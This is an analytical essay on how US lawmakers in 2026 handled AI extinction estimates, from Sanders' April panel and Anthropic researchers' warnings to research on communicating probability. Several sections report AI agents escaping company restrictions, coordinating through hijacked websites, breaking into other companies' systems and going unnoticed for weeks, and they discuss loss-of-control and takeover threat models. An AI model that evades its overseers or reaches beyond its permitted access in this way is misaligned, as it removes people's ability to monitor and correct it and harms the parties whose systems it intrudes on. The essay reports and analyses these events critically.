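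On the evening of April 29, Sanders hosted four scientists at the Capitol to discuss existential risk. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) describes a livestreamed panel of about 75 minutes that Sanders had convened, and he also called it a panel in his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. Two machine-written summaries, including Citizen Portal's *Experts tell Senate HELP committee unchecked AI development could threaten humanity* (2026), wrongly present it as a hearing of the Senate's health, education and labor committee. Sanders was the committee's senior minority member, not its chairman, but he did chair the panel, which may explain the error.

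The difference affects how much weight the figures deserve. The speakers weren't committee witnesses, and no opposing party had a chance to cross-examine them or invite its own experts. Quoting the panel as "Senate testimony" gives it an official standing it didn't have.

According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Sanders asked whether people like Hinton were exaggerating when they gave a 10 to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity. His question raised only the possibility that the number was too high, and he had just called AI "a runaway train with no brakes." Schumer's question in 2023 was vaguer, but it didn't start from anybody's estimate.

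Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, answered that Hinton and others were "sugarcoating it" and that the risk was probably "a lot higher than 20%." He cited a paper his group had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but didn't say what his group had measured. He then explained his answer by describing the companies' plans to build superintelligence and advising the audience to visit the Washington zoo and see which species was in the cages.

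David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, put the risk above 50%. He also mentioned Hinton's higher personal estimate, which the bill omits. Sanders replied, "That is very comforting."

Neither man was estimating quite what Hinton's quotation describes. Tegmark gave the risk that "we basically end civilization as we know it" if companies proceed with "completely unregulated AI," and Krueger's number applied "if we don't do anything." Some people could survive the end of civilization, and governments might do something. Suppose the risk is 55% without government action and 5% with strong action, and there is a 20% chance that governments do nothing. The overall risk is then

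0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 5% = 15%,

which is in the middle of Hinton's range. So a person could accept both Krueger's estimate and Hinton's. The gap between 55% and 5% would be more useful to a legislator, but nobody on the panel estimated the risk after regulation.

Krueger also said that several surveys show most AI experts see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad. For the large 2023 survey, "most" is accurate for at most one wording of the question, and only barely.

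Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, agreed that the danger was serious but gave no percentage. His reason was that nobody had scientific evidence of a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. He added that a provably 100% safe AI might be mathematically impossible. If it is, the federal reviewers in Sanders' bill would have to decide how much risk to accept in the products they approve.

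Broadband Breakfast reported that all four panelists thought warnings like Hinton's were not overstated, but the transcript supports this for only three. Sanders asked the fourth, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, whether countries were cooperating effectively, and Xue said they weren't, partly because of "great uncertainty" about the risks.

The panel was not a representative sample of expert opinion, because Tegmark had organized the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, Krueger had initiated that year's statement on extinction, and both Chinese scientists had joined a call to stop superintelligence. Schumer, by contrast, had also invited people who put the risk at zero.

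### How opponents replied

Most of the prominent criticism of Sanders' event with US and Chinese scientists was about China, not the probabilities. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. The Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders' idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) quotes Sanders telling reporters that if President Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, scientists from the two countries could too.

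Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had called the moratorium "idiocy" in March because he thought it would let China move faster. Xue told the panel that the idea of a race between the two countries was inaccurate, but offered no evidence that China would slow down if the United States did.

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, attacked the people giving the warnings. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, reported his view that humans were still in control of the technology. By November Sacks was blaming public distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex," according to Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Even if donors did spend that much, it wouldn't show whether the risk was 20% or 0.01%. At the April panel Sanders quoted a post Sacks had deleted, which called AGI "a potential successor species."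 Sacks may have changed his mind, or he may think AGI is far off.

Sanders also had critics who share his dislike of the AI industry. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who host a podcast on AI hype, described the panel as the latest stop on his "descent into doomerism" (Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*). Tegmark saw a coalition forming, and joked that it stretched from "Bernie to Bannon," meaning Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon (Axios (2026), in *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*). His example of what united them was concern about chatbots harming young people, which they could share whatever their p(doom).

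### From estimates to incidents

In a statement on May 11, Sanders asked Trump and Xi to work toward a treaty banning superintelligence. In a letter on August 10, Sanders (2026) demanded that Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg pause AI development. Neither document contained a probability. By the time of the letter, he could cite an OpenAI model's hacking of another company's computers in July, similar escapes reported by Anthropic and Meta, and researchers' use of AI to create new viruses.

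Sanders also invoked the companies' own promises. Meta had promised in 2025 to stop development if a model reached a "critical" level of risk that it couldn't reduce, and OpenAI had promised to halt at a "critical" level of capability until it had strong safeguards. Sanders declared that AI had reached this point. The incidents he listed show that the companies had lost control of particular models, but he didn't compare them with either company's definition of "critical," so the companies could reply that their promises didn't yet apply.

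## The Anthropic warnings and the response of Congress, September to December 2026

On September 3, 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligence, again arguing mainly from incidents. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, describes how more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, found a way onto the internet. The agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. One message read, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The announcement also mentions break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models but gives no probability of extinction.

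The Senate was in recess until September 14, according to Irwin's *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026). Reports of AI agents escaping their restrictions continued during the recess. On September 4 the press learned that OpenAI's agents had also hacked a German website in May and used it as a message board, and that company officials had known for weeks without announcing it.

### The posts

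On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because he no longer thought anyone could develop AI safely. He wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all," and that this could happen "by the end of the decade." The progressive news site Common Dreams reported that he also accused them of "gambling with our lives." Coxon had previously worked at OpenAI. He had been at Anthropic for four months and gave up his shares when he left, according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*.

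Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and put the probability at over 10% "within the next decade" (quoted in Reuters, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules*, 2026). A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, then posted a similar warning.

| Speaker | Outcome | Period | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
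| Coxon | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | "could" |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | Next ten years | Over 10% |
| Marks | Extinction or "similarly bad outcomes" | "the next few years" | "could" |

Coxon was describing what other people believe, and his "could" is consistent with anything from a remote chance to a near certainty. Hubinger used "we" only for the same "could" claim and gave the 10% as his own estimate, introducing it with "I personally think." If that risk is spread evenly over ten years, about 4% falls before the end of 2030, so Hubinger could agree with Coxon and still expect humanity to survive the decade.

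Hubinger named both an outcome and a period, but "over 10%" is only a lower limit, so it is consistent with an estimate of 11% or 80%. The words that news outlets quoted also don't make clear whether he was assuming that governments would step in.

Hubinger's estimate is higher than the bottom of Hinton's range, although both figures are 10%, because it covers a shorter period. Common Dreams later reported that Hinton's 10 to 20% covers the next three decades. If the risk is the same every year, Hinton's range comes to between 3.5% and 7.2% over ten years, which is below Hubinger's minimum of 10% for the same period. Over thirty years, Hubinger's rate would give a risk of at least 27%. The difference would shrink if Hinton expects most of the danger in the first decade.

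Journalists soon changed or omitted these details. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reported that Coxon claimed AI could kill everyone within a decade, more than twice the time he gave. Solender's article quotes Marks on human extinction but omits the words "(or similarly bad outcomes)," which Common Dreams included. A lawmaker who read only the shorter quotation would think Marks had made a narrower claim than he did.

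### Why a familiar number sounded like an admission

Sanders responded that "the very people building this technology admit" it could threaten humanity's future. Hinton, Musk and Amodei had been giving similar percentages in public for years, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* pointed out, and Sanders had already put one of those percentages into a bill. The word "admit" wrongly suggests that they had been hiding the risk. Coxon's post still drew more than 110 million views.

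Part of the reason was who was speaking. American courts more readily accept second-hand reports of statements that damaged the speaker's interests, because people seldom make such statements unless they believe them. Coxon had given up shares in a company that was weeks from going public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Hubinger led the team responsible for making Anthropic's models safe, and he added that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios compared this to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

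The comparison with Boeing explains the public reaction well, but it makes Hubinger's number sound more solid than it is. Boeing's head of safety would have test results and failure rates for each part. Hubinger has seen more of Anthropic's models than outsiders have, but nobody has a method for turning such experience into a probability of extinction. Axios notes that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. People who fear AI are more likely to take a job in AI safety, so high estimates from a safety team aren't surprising. His post is much stronger evidence of what he believes than of the actual risk.

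Many people wondered why anyone who believed this would keep building AI. Marks attributed it to commercial incentives and to developers' belief that they are racing against less responsible companies, which might abuse the technology or develop it less safely. The second reason is coherent. An employee who thinks the risk is 10%, but would rise to 11% if Anthropic stopped and a more careless company took the lead, could want Anthropic to continue and also want a law that stops every company. If Marks is right about his colleagues, their estimates support legislation more strongly than they support resigning.

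Others thought Hubinger's post was a public relations blunder, or else deliberate fear marketing before the stock sale. People who suspected marketing reasoned that a product capable of killing everyone must also be very valuable. That explanation doesn't fit Coxon, who gave up his shares. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) reports that he suggested a pause on AI development could be a solution, and a pause would hurt the company's sales. Marketing is harder to rule out as a motive for Hubinger, who stayed, but telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its future products would be an odd way to attract them.

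### How members of Congress responded

The House was also away that week, so members responded mostly on social media and to reporters, outside the legislative record. Dozens, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action, according to Solender. None of the members quoted by Axios, Reuters or Common Dreams repeated Hubinger's 10%. They were reacting to insiders' fear, and the exact number seems to have mattered little.

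Johnny Olszewski, a Maryland Democrat, told Axios, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency." Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI, and Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wrote that Washington had to "wake up and take this seriously." Casar called the situation an emergency and asked for hearings and a vote on the ban.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill that would require developers to build a "kill switch" into every AI system so that a person could shut it down. A legislator with almost any p(doom) could support this, because it would also help in smaller accidents. A kill switch would be less useful against a model that had already copied itself to someone else's computers.

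Lieu had introduced the bill with Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had asked for a "red line" at the 2025 hearing on China. Moran was more cautious about the new warnings, though he supported the kill switch. He wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking."

In the Senate, Ted Cruz was drafting a bill on catastrophic AI risks with Majority Leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that the talks could advance in the week of September 14 and that OpenAI was their strongest supporter. There was little consensus in Congress more broadly, and the members who wanted to act favored measures ranging from a shutdown mechanism to a prison sentence for building superintelligence.

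Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, a temporary panel that could study the subject full time. Lieu had privately suggested one to House Democratic leaders. Some members objected that it might compete with existing committees, though most of Solender's sources thought the idea had wide support. Such a committee might have time to examine where a number like Hubinger's comes from, which a senator can't do in five minutes of questioning.

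House leaders showed no sign of hurry. The House had only four working days left before the November election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to spend part of them on a narrow bill about data centers. On September 29, after a meeting on AI, he appeared at the White House with President Trump, Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Musk, who has put the risk of catastrophe as high as 20%. Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

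Many Democrats were already discussing what they would do in 2027 if they won a majority. Joe Morelle of New York wanted AI to be a top priority of the next Congress. Greg Landsman of Ohio said that fixing the deficit would take decades but that regulating AI was "so straightforward," because everyone wanted it, including the industry. Agreeing on specific rules is harder, though. A company that supports safety tests may oppose a ban, and members' choice between the two depends on how large they think the danger is.

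### The member who distrusts extreme predictions

One senior Democrat on a committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong. People who make "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility, the lawmaker said.

This can be a sensible way to treat a stranger's claim. Suppose the lawmaker thinks that half of all witnesses are reliable, that only 1% of reliable witnesses would put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, and that 20% of unreliable ones would. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a witness who says 10% is reliable is then

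(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 5%.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that only 1% of reliable witnesses would make such a prediction. In Katja Grace's 2023 survey, at least 41% of AI researchers gave a 10% or greater chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. If 40% of reliable witnesses would say the same, the probability that the witness is reliable rises from 5% to 67%, and he is more credible after making the prediction than before. Hubinger's claim is more extreme than theirs, because he allowed only ten years and counted only extinction, so the right figure for him may be somewhere in between. If the lawmaker was mistaken, it was probably about how common such views are among experts.

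The same lawmaker agreed that Congress needed a better understanding of AI and supported the select committee, partly because it would spare other members' staff from having to learn the subject. This anonymous remark shows that a frightening warning can put off someone who is open to acting on AI, though it doesn't show how many colleagues feel the same way.

### Hearings

Critics faulted Congress for holding too few hearings on AI. Common Dreams quoted the journalist Eric Michael Garcia, who complained of "almost zero hearings" on AI's threat to national security, privacy and employment. It also quoted Paul Williams of the Center for Public Enterprise, who wrote that the Senate Commerce Committee had scheduled no AI hearings for the next four months and that its top priority was a bill on college sports.

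Garcia exaggerated. Curi wrote the same day that Congress had held many roundtables, briefings and hearings on AI, and the House hearing of June 2025 dealt with national security at length. Williams' point is narrower and applies only to the schedule as of September 9, since committees can add hearings at short notice. Cruz's staff could also draft a bill without a hearing.

By early December, apparently no committee had publicly questioned Coxon or Hubinger. Republicans arranged interviews with Nvidia's Huang, but behind closed doors and without the House Intelligence Committee. Jim Himes, the Connecticut Democrat who is due to lead that committee in January, objected that this "may delay getting to the truth." Congress had therefore not publicly examined the widely read extinction estimate or questioned the people who thought it absurd.

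### The Pentagon and the president

On September 10 Trump said he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction, Reuters reported. He gave no probability, and "no concerns" could mean that he thinks extinction is impossible, thinks it is very unlikely, or trusts the companies to prevent it.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was more dismissive. He told a defense industry conference that the warnings were little more than fear of data centers and of change, put into well-written tweets. He said people kept predicting mass unemployment or the end of humanity, and that competition, cooperation between companies and open communication with the government could reduce the risks enough, according to the Korea Daily.

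Michael argues from past panics, much as Omaar did at Schumer's forum in 2023. Those false alarms are a reason to start with a low estimate, but they came before AI agents were breaking into companies, so they are less reassuring now. Michael's remedy also assumes that competition makes AI safer, but Marks had just said that competition was why people who feared extinction kept working.

The Pentagon was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which had sued after the department declared it a supply-chain risk. Michael said that 90% of the department's classified AI work had already moved to other suppliers. The dispute gave him a motive to belittle the company's researchers, just as the stock sale gave others a reason to suspect them, but neither the dispute nor the sale is evidence about the size of the risk.

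### The closed briefing

Sanders wrote to fellow senators that Congress needed "SERIOUS discussions" about AI, and cited Coxon's post. He invited them to a one-hour private briefing on September 16. The planned speakers were Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

There appears to be no public record of which senators attended or what they heard. Schumer's 2023 forum was closed too, but its participants published written statements and talked to reporters about their p(doom). If Hinton repeated his estimate of 10 to 20% in September, it may have influenced senators without being recorded publicly.

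The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* noted that no one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak, and contrasted this with the 2023 forums, where senators asked company executives what rules they could accept. Leaving the companies out prevented them from steering the discussion, but it also meant senators couldn't ask OpenAI why it had taken nearly two weeks to notice what its agents were doing. Schumer's panel had included people who put p(doom) at zero, and these three speakers seem very unlikely to do so.

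Cotra was an unusual choice for a meeting about extinction because she could describe events that had already happened. Senators could ask her what the agents did, how she knew, and what would have stopped them, and her answers would not depend on a forecast. That week, six research groups reported that the agents had passed messages through at least ten other websites, none of which OpenAI had disclosed.

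### Incidents as a substitute for probabilities

The July break-ins probably didn't make Sanders drop Hinton's 10 to 20% estimate, because he had already left it out of his May statement. In April he was still asking his panel about it, according to the transcript in Pekingnology. His August letter and September announcement relied on the break-ins, which gave him something better to use in its place.

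Other members also found specific incidents useful. Senator Josh Hawley, who in 2023 had worried more about corporate power than extinction, sent a formal inquiry about the Hugging Face break-in. A senator can demand documents about an event and find out whether a company is telling the truth, but can do little with a 10% estimate of catastrophic risk except ask the forecaster to explain it.

Incidents don't reveal the probability of extinction, however, and people can disagree about what they imply. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI will be very hard to control. She expects break-ins like those of 2026 with 90% probability if it is hard to control, and with 60% probability if it isn't, because new technology often fails at first. After learning of the break-ins, she should raise her 20% to

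(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%.

A colleague who thought break-ins only 10% likely if AI is controllable should raise their estimate of the chance that AI is hard to control from 20% to 69%. Both people accept the same facts and reasoning, but one ends up at 27% and the other at 69%. Neither figure is the chance that AI kills everyone.

The Sanders and Casar announcement reports that researchers have used AI to create new viruses, infers that AI "could" help develop biological weapons, and adds that these "might" kill tens of millions of people. Readers can verify the first claim, but the announcement gives no probability for either of the other two. Even tens of millions of deaths would be less than 1% of humanity.

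The messages between agents are harder still to interpret. Language models learn from human writing, including a great deal of science fiction, so a message like "We should obey collective" may echo those stories rather than signal the start of a rebellion. The agents' actions are better evidence. They got around restrictions that OpenAI had deliberately imposed, and nobody at the company noticed for almost two weeks.

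*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported on September 23 that the sponsors had released the bill itself. By then, technology executives were urging the United Nations to act as well.

### Christiano stops giving numbers

Paul Christiano gave some of the most detailed probability estimates of 2023, including a 22% chance of an AI takeover. When he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee on September 9, 2026, he described the danger in words, as a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

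Christiano also wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment," he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that in this case "most people could die." "I expect" implies that he puts the chance of losing control above 50%, but only if someone builds superintelligence without better alignment. He didn't estimate how likely that is, and "could" doesn't specify how likely most people are to die afterward, so the overall risk might be 1% or 50%.

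In November, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he thought there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years," as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He gave a definite period, which he had not done in 2023, but he was vaguer about the likelihood. How likely something must be to count as a high risk depends on how bad it would be. A surgeon would call a 10% chance of death a high risk, for example. Christiano may mean that a takeover is likely, or only that it is far likelier than anyone should tolerate.

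He has almost certainly become more worried about the near future, but the wording doesn't show how much more. If he had given another percentage, a legislator could have compared it with his 22%.

### The December speech

On December 2, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency." Under the National Emergencies Act, only the president can declare one. No vote followed, and his bill had not moved since it reached the Senate Commerce Committee in September, according to Gioino's *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026).

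Sanders said he was "increasingly terrified" of AI becoming smarter than people. He saw "a real possibility" that it could escape human control and threaten humanity's existence (Giella 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). He cited Hinton and Bengio on extinction. According to Curi's preview, *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (2026), his prepared text also drew on warnings from Amodei, Musk, Christiano and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, about losing control of AI. *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a National Emergency* (Faisal 2026) gives some of the figures from the published remarks.

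| Figure | What it measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | Americans who think Congress isn't doing enough to regulate AI | Faisal |
| 46 of 47 | Communities that voted to halt or limit data center construction | Faisal |
| "Many millions" | Jobs that AI might eliminate | Gioino |
| More than 1,000 | Scientists warning about loss of control | Curi |
| "Hundreds of millions of dollars" | The technology industry's campaign contributions and lobbying | Giella |

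None of these is a probability of catastrophe. Press accounts of the speech don't mention one, though Sanders quoted so many people that one of the quotations could have included a percentage. His March bill had cited Hinton on how large the risk was, but his most exact figures in December were about voters. Those figures are good evidence that regulating AI would be popular, but they don't show what voters think about extinction, since someone may vote against a data center because of her electricity bill.

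Sanders also quoted Amodei as saying there was "ample evidence" that AI systems are unpredictable and hard to control. He used this quotation instead of Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly." Because the quotation refers to existing evidence, a skeptical colleague can ask to see it.

Sanders also cited outages a few weeks earlier that had disrupted banks, air travel, email and an internal messaging system at the National Security Agency. He said these might be the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns in essential services. The administration denied that they were major coordinated cyberattacks. Investigators are much more likely to settle a dispute about the cause of an incident than one about a forecast.

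Sanders said officials would investigate a toymaker whose product injured children and shut down a restaurant whose food made customers sick, yet Congress lets AI companies release a product that experts warn "could potentially wipe out all of humanity." In both examples, officials act after the harm has happened, and nobody could investigate after an extinction. Bengio's 2023 comparison with new medicines, which are tested before sale, would have suited his argument better.

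### "Rather be safe than sorry"

Near the end of the speech, Sanders granted that the experts' fears might be misplaced and that AI might develop safely. But he said he "would rather be safe than sorry," an argument that doesn't seem to depend on a numerical estimate of the risk.

Decision theorists have a rule called minimax regret, which picks the choice whose worst possible loss, compared with the best alternative, is smallest. If Congress bans superintelligence, the worst case is that it would have been safe and people lose its benefits. If Congress allows it, the worst case is that it kills everyone. Most people would consider the second loss larger, so the rule favors the ban, however unlikely extinction is.

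This is also its weakness, because the same rule would have stopped physicists from switching on the Large Hadron Collider, which someone had imagined destroying the Earth. To treat AI more strictly than the collider, a legislator has to believe that AI is more likely to cause a disaster, which brings probability back into the argument. Sanders implicitly accepts this by quoting so many experts.

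The rule also holds only if a ban would keep people safe. If the ban moved the research to a country with fewer precautions, a catastrophe could still happen. Sanders' bill would make it U.S. policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the American ban wouldn't depend on reaching one.

"Better safe than sorry" is probably enough to justify a cheap measure such as Lieu's kill switch. But a permanent worldwide ban had a break-even probability of about 13%, using Stuart Russell's estimate of what human-level AI would be worth, and "a real possibility" could mean a risk above or below that. A senator who thinks the risk is 1% and one who thinks it is 30% could both agree with the whole speech and still vote differently on the bill.

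The bill will expire with the current Congress in January 2027, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, so they will decide which bills get a vote and which company heads have to testify. Sanders is due to chair the Senate's health, education and labor committee, where he can hold hearings on AI's dangers, but the ban would probably go back to the Commerce Committee.

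## What studies of legislators and expert testimony show

In March 2026 Sanders quoted Hinton's estimate as a percentage, and in December he told the Senate of "a real possibility". Researchers have tested how people, sometimes including officials, respond to both kinds of statement. The experiments described here dealt with military raids, global warming, schools and care for the elderly, not with extinction by AI. They are most useful where the task is similar, such as interpreting a probability word, and less useful where participants could check their answers, because nobody can check an estimate of p(doom) that way.

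### Words and numbers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, gives its probability words fixed meanings. For example, "very likely" means more than 90% and "unlikely" means less than 33%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarizes a test of this scale with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey.

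In every sample, people read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu teaches, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%. These participants had the IPCC's table of official meanings, so publishing a table is evidently not enough to prevent misreading.

Other participants, chosen at random, saw the range beside the word every time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)." Their interpretations were closer to the official meanings and varied less. For the most extreme words, the share of correct readings doubled. But Verma, Howgego and Padma reported that only about 40% of people who saw the numbers gave matching percentages. Budescu told them that some participants' own opinions about the climate may have influenced their answers.

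The IPCC's definitions are part of the problem. Researchers asked Americans what they meant by the same words in daily life, and the ranges they gave for "very likely" and "very unlikely" were much wider and less extreme than the IPCC's. The researchers redrew the scale to fit these answers and tested it on British and Australian responses. About 40% of those responses fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones.

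Members of the public took this test, not legislators, but the results were so consistent across languages that politicians probably make the same mistake. The mistake could undermine attempts to reassure people about AI. If readers treat "very unlikely" as the mirror image of "very likely," they will take it to mean about 30%. A committee that called extinction "very unlikely," meaning less than 10%, could leave those readers with a higher estimate than Hinton's.

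Organizations also define probability words differently. Hinton's 10 to 20% is "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, "highly unlikely" on the British intelligence scale and "very unlikely" on the American one. A committee could avoid the confusion by writing the numerical range next to the word.

### Do percentages make guesses look scientific?

Many officials avoid percentages because they fear that a number will make a guess look rigorous. In 2015 the U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to express likelihood as a percentage. Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar worry about p(doom).

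In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this fear on 407 national security officials at two American military colleges. Most were U.S. officers at about the rank of colonel, and the rest were civilian officials and foreign officers. Another 3,017 people took part online. In the first of two experiments, participants read about proposed operations, such as a raid to free hostages from the Islamic State. Some read the chances in words and others in numbers.

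| Judgment in one version of the hostage story | In words | In numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The hostages are at the suspected compound | Likely | 65% |
| If they are there, special forces can bring them out alive | Very likely | 80% |
| ISIS will wound or kill American soldiers | Even chance | 50% |
| The raid will wound or kill civilians | Unlikely | 35% |

Participants then rated their support for the operation from 1 to 7. Those who saw percentages gave less support, though they should have been more eager to act if percentages made guesses look solid. At Air University, where 199 officials read only this story, support averaged 5.33 with words and 4.52 with percentages. Among online participants, who read about several kinds of operation, support was 0.45 points lower with percentages.

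The result was weaker at the National War College, where 208 officials took the longer survey. Numbers lowered their support by only 0.10 points overall, which could easily be chance, but by 0.92 points for the version of the hostage story in the table. The evidence that numbers encourage caution among officials therefore comes mostly from one story.

Friedman and colleagues do not settle why numbers would have this effect. One possible reason is that people can multiply them. "Likely" and "very likely" both sound encouraging, but multiplying 65% by 80% gives 52%, so the raid has only slightly better than an even chance of saving anyone. A legislator could do the same arithmetic if p(doom) were split into the chance that AGI arrives and the chance that it then causes disaster.

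It is harder to predict what caution would mean in a vote on AI, because one senator might consider building superintelligence the risky action while another might consider a moratorium risky. At Air University, numbers also raised support for waiting to gather more information, from 3.14 to 4.11. If legislators respond in the same way, a percentage might do more to help a bill that requires testing than a bill that imposes a ban.

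The stories also warned that the analysts' judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information. Sanders' bill gives Hinton's figure without such a warning, so the number might impress readers more. The chances in the hostage story were also fairly large. People may handle 65% sensibly and still have little sense of the difference between 3% and 0.38%, the median expert and superforecaster estimates in the 2022 tournament.

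The second experiment concerned the people who produce estimates. Officials answered 35 questions about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, either with percentages or with one of seven phrases. The researchers converted the phrases to numbers and gave each answer a Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false.

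Officials who used percentages scored 14% worse on average than those who used phrases, mainly because they were overconfident. Their answers averaged 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 for the other group. The difference in scores depends on how the researchers converted the phrases into numbers, and another reasonable method reduced it to 6%. Among the more accurate half of the officials, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

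An AI expert who has to give a number may become overconfident in the same way. When Schumer asked seventeen people for their p(doom) in 2023, several said zero, which is as confident as a forecast can be. For questions about world affairs, researchers can identify the weakest forecasters and train them. Friedman and colleagues cite evidence that an hour of training noticeably reduces overconfidence. Nobody can score extinction forecasts for accuracy, so a senator can't tell which witnesses need such training.

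### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

A witness may leave out the uncertainty in an estimate for fear of seeming incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people that tested whether this fear is justified. Participants read a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain, either alone, with a range, or with a sentence saying that the true number could be higher or lower.

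The table combines the first four experiments. It gives effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers normally vary.

| Change compared with giving the figure alone | Range added | Sentence added |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

A range made people see the figure as less certain but barely reduced their trust in it, and had no detectable effect on their trust in the source. A vague sentence about the uncertainty reduced trust more. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw different versions of an article about unemployment. Adding a range of 3.7% to 4.1% to the unemployment rate of 3.9% again made the figure seem less certain without significantly lowering trust.

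This suggests that a witness loses little trust by giving a range for p(doom). Sanders' bill omits Hinton's remark that such estimates are a "wild guess," which would probably have reduced trust in his figure more than the range does.

In the experiments, the range for the number of unemployed people went only about 5% above and below the estimate, but the range for a fall in unemployment of 116,000 ran from 17,000 to 215,000. Adding that wider range didn't significantly lower trust in the figure, although writing it as "±99,000" did. Researchers' answers about AI vary even more, with a median of 5% and a middle 90% that runs from 0 to 70%. A range that wide might, and should, reduce trust in any single figure. Participants were also judging statisticians' measurements, not forecasts. The experiments didn't test extreme predictions either, which an anonymous senior Democrat had said make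 people less credible.

The second experiment gives reason to doubt that ranges will solve the problem. The researchers halved the width of the range for some participants and doubled it for others, but this made no significant difference to how uncertain the figure seemed. People noticed that there was a range but apparently paid little attention to its size.

### Variance neglect

Economists call a similar mistake variance neglect, which means giving too little weight to how uncertain an estimate is when updating on it. In a simple statistical model, a listener has a belief and hears a new estimate, both of which are uncertain. She should then move to

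new belief = old belief + k × (estimate − old belief),

where k = V / (V + W). V is the variance of her own belief, or the square of its standard deviation, and W is the variance of the new estimate. The more uncertain the estimate is, the larger W becomes and the less she should move.

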